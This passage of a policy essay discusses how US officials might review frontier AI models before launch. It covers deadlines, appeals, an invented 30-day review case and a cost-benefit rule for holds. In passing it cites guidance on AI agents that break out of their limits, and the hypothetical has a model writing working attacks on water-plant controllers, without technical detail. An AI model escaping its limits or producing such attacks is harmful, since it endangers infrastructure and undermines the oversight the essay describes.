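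Officials from the civilian agency and the objecting agency should then repeat the disputed tests together, with the developer's engineers present for everything that isn't classified, because none of these groups knows enough to judge the danger alone. Civilian and security staff can already work together on guidance, though agreeing on whether to stop a launch is harder. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published joint guidance on preparing for AI agents that break out of their limits, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes.

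The FRONTIER Act would also require the largest developers to hire a private tester, called an "independent verification organization", licensed by Commerce. The organisation would report at least every six months and alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could revoke its licence if the organisation approved inadequate safeguards. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing technical standards into law, because the testers' methods can change as models do. But the developer chooses the organisation, and the bill protects the organisation from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster, so a great deal would depend on Commerce's willingness to revoke licences.

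Private testers could do most of the routine work. They are less useful in a dispute over classified evidence, unless some of their staff have security clearances.

### Deadlines, deadlock and silence

Executive Order 14409 gives officials up to 30 days with a model but has no rule for what happens after that. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days and let it extend its review once, by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could launch the model. De Mooy also wants release to be the default, and would require officials who want to restrict a model for longer to name the law that allows it and give their reasons.

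With release as the default, officials can't stop a model by ignoring it, as BIS can with an export. But an understaffed agency might let a harmful model through, or object to every complicated model to avoid missing the deadline. Those risks seem acceptable for a model hosted on the developer's own servers, since the developer can withdraw it. A sensible version of this default would let the developer launch under the conditions it last offered.

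Model weights can't be recalled once they are released, so officials may need one extension of the hold in those cases, signed by a department head. Holds on weights would also face the strongest constitutional challenge, because a ban on posting weights looks much like the ban on posting source code in the *Bernstein* case. A short, fixed hold with prompt court review would be easier to defend.

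If the civilian official and the security agency still disagree at the end, the official should decide. The agency's head could then appeal once, in writing, to the president. Three days to appeal and seven for the president to answer would be enough. If the president doesn't answer in that time, the official's decision would stand. The three appeals in the export procedure would take too long for an AI model.

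### Reasons and appeals

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed appeal procedure of the bills. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, but must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after the request to hold it and rule. If both use all their time, the ruling comes on day 40, and the Secretary has until the provisional order expires on day 45 to issue a final order. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding based on the current facts.

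At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. This is much more than Anthropic got in June. But the bill has no exception for classified information, so the NSA might withhold its best evidence from Commerce to keep a company from reading it. An unclassified summary, or access for a company lawyer with a security clearance, would reduce that problem.

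Judges could review a final order, but they could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A ban as short as the 18-day one on Fable 5 could therefore end before the developer could bring any other court challenge. A quick court hearing on provisional orders after, say, ten days would fix this, though judges would have to decide on limited evidence.

The Iranian agency Mehr News, relaying Reuters and Politico, described a bill that goes further. Under that bill, no agency could suspend a model itself, so Commerce would ask a judge to stop it. This may be a garbled description of the FRONTIER Act, which has the same thresholds for deaths and damage. Asking a judge first would protect developers better, but it would be slow in an emergency unless the judge could issue a temporary order within hours.

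The FRONTIER Act would also bar everyone in the executive branch, including the president, from using another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would block some repeats of the June action, but probably not all, because a future secretary could call a risk like the one Lutnick cited serious but not catastrophic and use export law again.

The Center for American Progress supports a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The override would do little to constrain a determined president. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress has had to pass a law to reverse an executive decision, and the president can veto that law.

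The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to publish its final orders, with sensitive details removed, but not its provisional ones. Congressional committees would get copies of the provisional orders within three days. De Mooy proposes also publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. When she wrote in August, about 100 organisations had early access, and nobody outside the government knew why officials had picked them. If officials stopped reporting, an inspector general or Congress would be told, and the officials' powers could eventually expire.

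### An invented case

The following hypothetical case assumes that Congress has created a civilian review agency whose head makes the final decision, and that a developer wants to launch a model on its own servers after a 30-day review.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer gives the review agency and the NSA access. All three agree in writing on the tools, prompts and number of attempts for each test. |
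| 12 | The NSA's director signs an objection. In 6 of 20 attempts, the model wrote a working attack on a controller that runs pumps at water plants. The director wants a delay until the developer prevents this. |
| 13 | The developer receives an unclassified summary. |
| 14–19 | The agency, the NSA and the developer repeat the test. The model succeeds in 7 of 20 attempts when it has the controller's engineering manuals, but in only 1 of 20 without them. The best open model fails every time. |
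| 20 | The developer offers to block requests about such controllers for ordinary users, give the full version only to water companies and the controller's maker, and report any bypass within a day. |
| 21–26 | The three test the block. One attempt in 60 gets through. |
| 27 | The NSA asks for 14 more days. |
| 30 | The agency's head approves the launch on the developer's conditions and publishes the reasons. |

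The retest narrowed the disagreement about the model to whether attackers have the manuals. The NSA could settle that question by showing its intelligence to agency staff with clearances, while the developer worked on the block without seeing the intelligence.

With one success in only 60 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. Even 60 failures in a row would be consistent with a rate of about 5%, so waiting for a perfect result would not have proved the block perfect. The agency's head could reasonably approve the launch because the developer could withdraw the model if someone found a reliable bypass, and because the conditions would protect the plants while the maker repaired the controller. The conditions would end once the water companies had installed the repair.

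If the developer had planned to post the weights, users could have removed the block. The agency's head would then have had to refuse the release or delay it until the water companies repaired their controllers. If the NSA had objected on day 29, it should have had to explain what it had learned since day 12.

### When a longer hold is worth its cost

Suppose instead that the developer had no block ready on day 30 and needed 14 more days to build one. A hold is worth its cost if:

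(p0 − p1) × H × (1 − s) > c × d

Here p0 is the chance of serious harm if the developer launches without the fix, and p1 is the chance with it. H is the loss if the harm happens, and s is the share of that harm that other available models would cause anyway. The hold lasts d days and costs c per day.

If the fix reduces the chance of a $10 billion loss from 2% to 0.5% and no other model could cause the same harm, the hold prevents an expected loss of $150 million. At $5 million a day, a 14-day hold costs $70 million, so it is worthwhile. If other models would cause 60% of the harm anyway (s = 0.6), the benefit falls to $60 million and the hold is no longer worthwhile. A 14-day hold breaks even when s is about 0.53. The longest worthwhile hold is 30 days if s is zero and 12 days if s is 0.6.

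The rule makes both sides say which number they dispute. The NSA usually knows most about H and about who might attack, the developer about c, and the joint testers about s. The FRONTIER Act would treat s differently, ignoring information that the public can already get in a similar form unless the only other source is another AI model. Officials could therefore restrict a model even if a competing one gave the same answers.

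The rule's biggest weakness is that nobody can measure p0 to within a percentage point. If the fix lowered the chance of harm by only 0.6 points instead of 1.5, the benefit would be $60 million and the hold would fail the rule's test even with s at zero. Officials should run the calculation with a range of values and distrust a result that depends on one guess.

It also treats a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million, although a society may reasonably pay extra to avoid disasters. It assigns no separate value to lives, or to waiting to learn more before an irreversible step such as posting weights. The daily cost should include the harm to people who would have used the model to defend their own systems, which is hard to estimate and easy to forget. The value of s can also rise during the hold if a competitor launches.

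Officials should consider the cheapest condition that deals with most of the danger before they consider stopping the launch, because comparing only a full hold with an unrestricted launch can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the developer could launch on day 30 with all cyber functions switched off, which would cost $1 million a day for 14 days and cut the chance of harm from 2% to 0.8%. The net benefit would be $106 million, compared with $80 million for the full hold.

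### Signs that officials are bypassing the procedure, or that someone has captured it

Each of these can have an innocent explanation, but an inspector who finds several should ask for the complete file.

- Officials ask for a delay by phone, and nobody signs an objection.
- The announcement comes before the written reasons.
- After losing under the procedure, an agency gets the same result under another law.
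- The hold grows longer although the evidence hasn't changed.
- A competitor supplies the main evidence and no government tester reproduces it.
- The testers stop publishing, or start reporting to an office that wants a particular result.
- The conditions have nothing to do with the stated harm, such as a share of revenue or a change in the model's political answers.
- Developers with friends in the White House get faster reviews than others with similar models.
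- The agency that calls a model too dangerous for the public is expanding its own use of it without extra precautions.
- Over several years, the civilian official never rejects an objection, or never accepts one.
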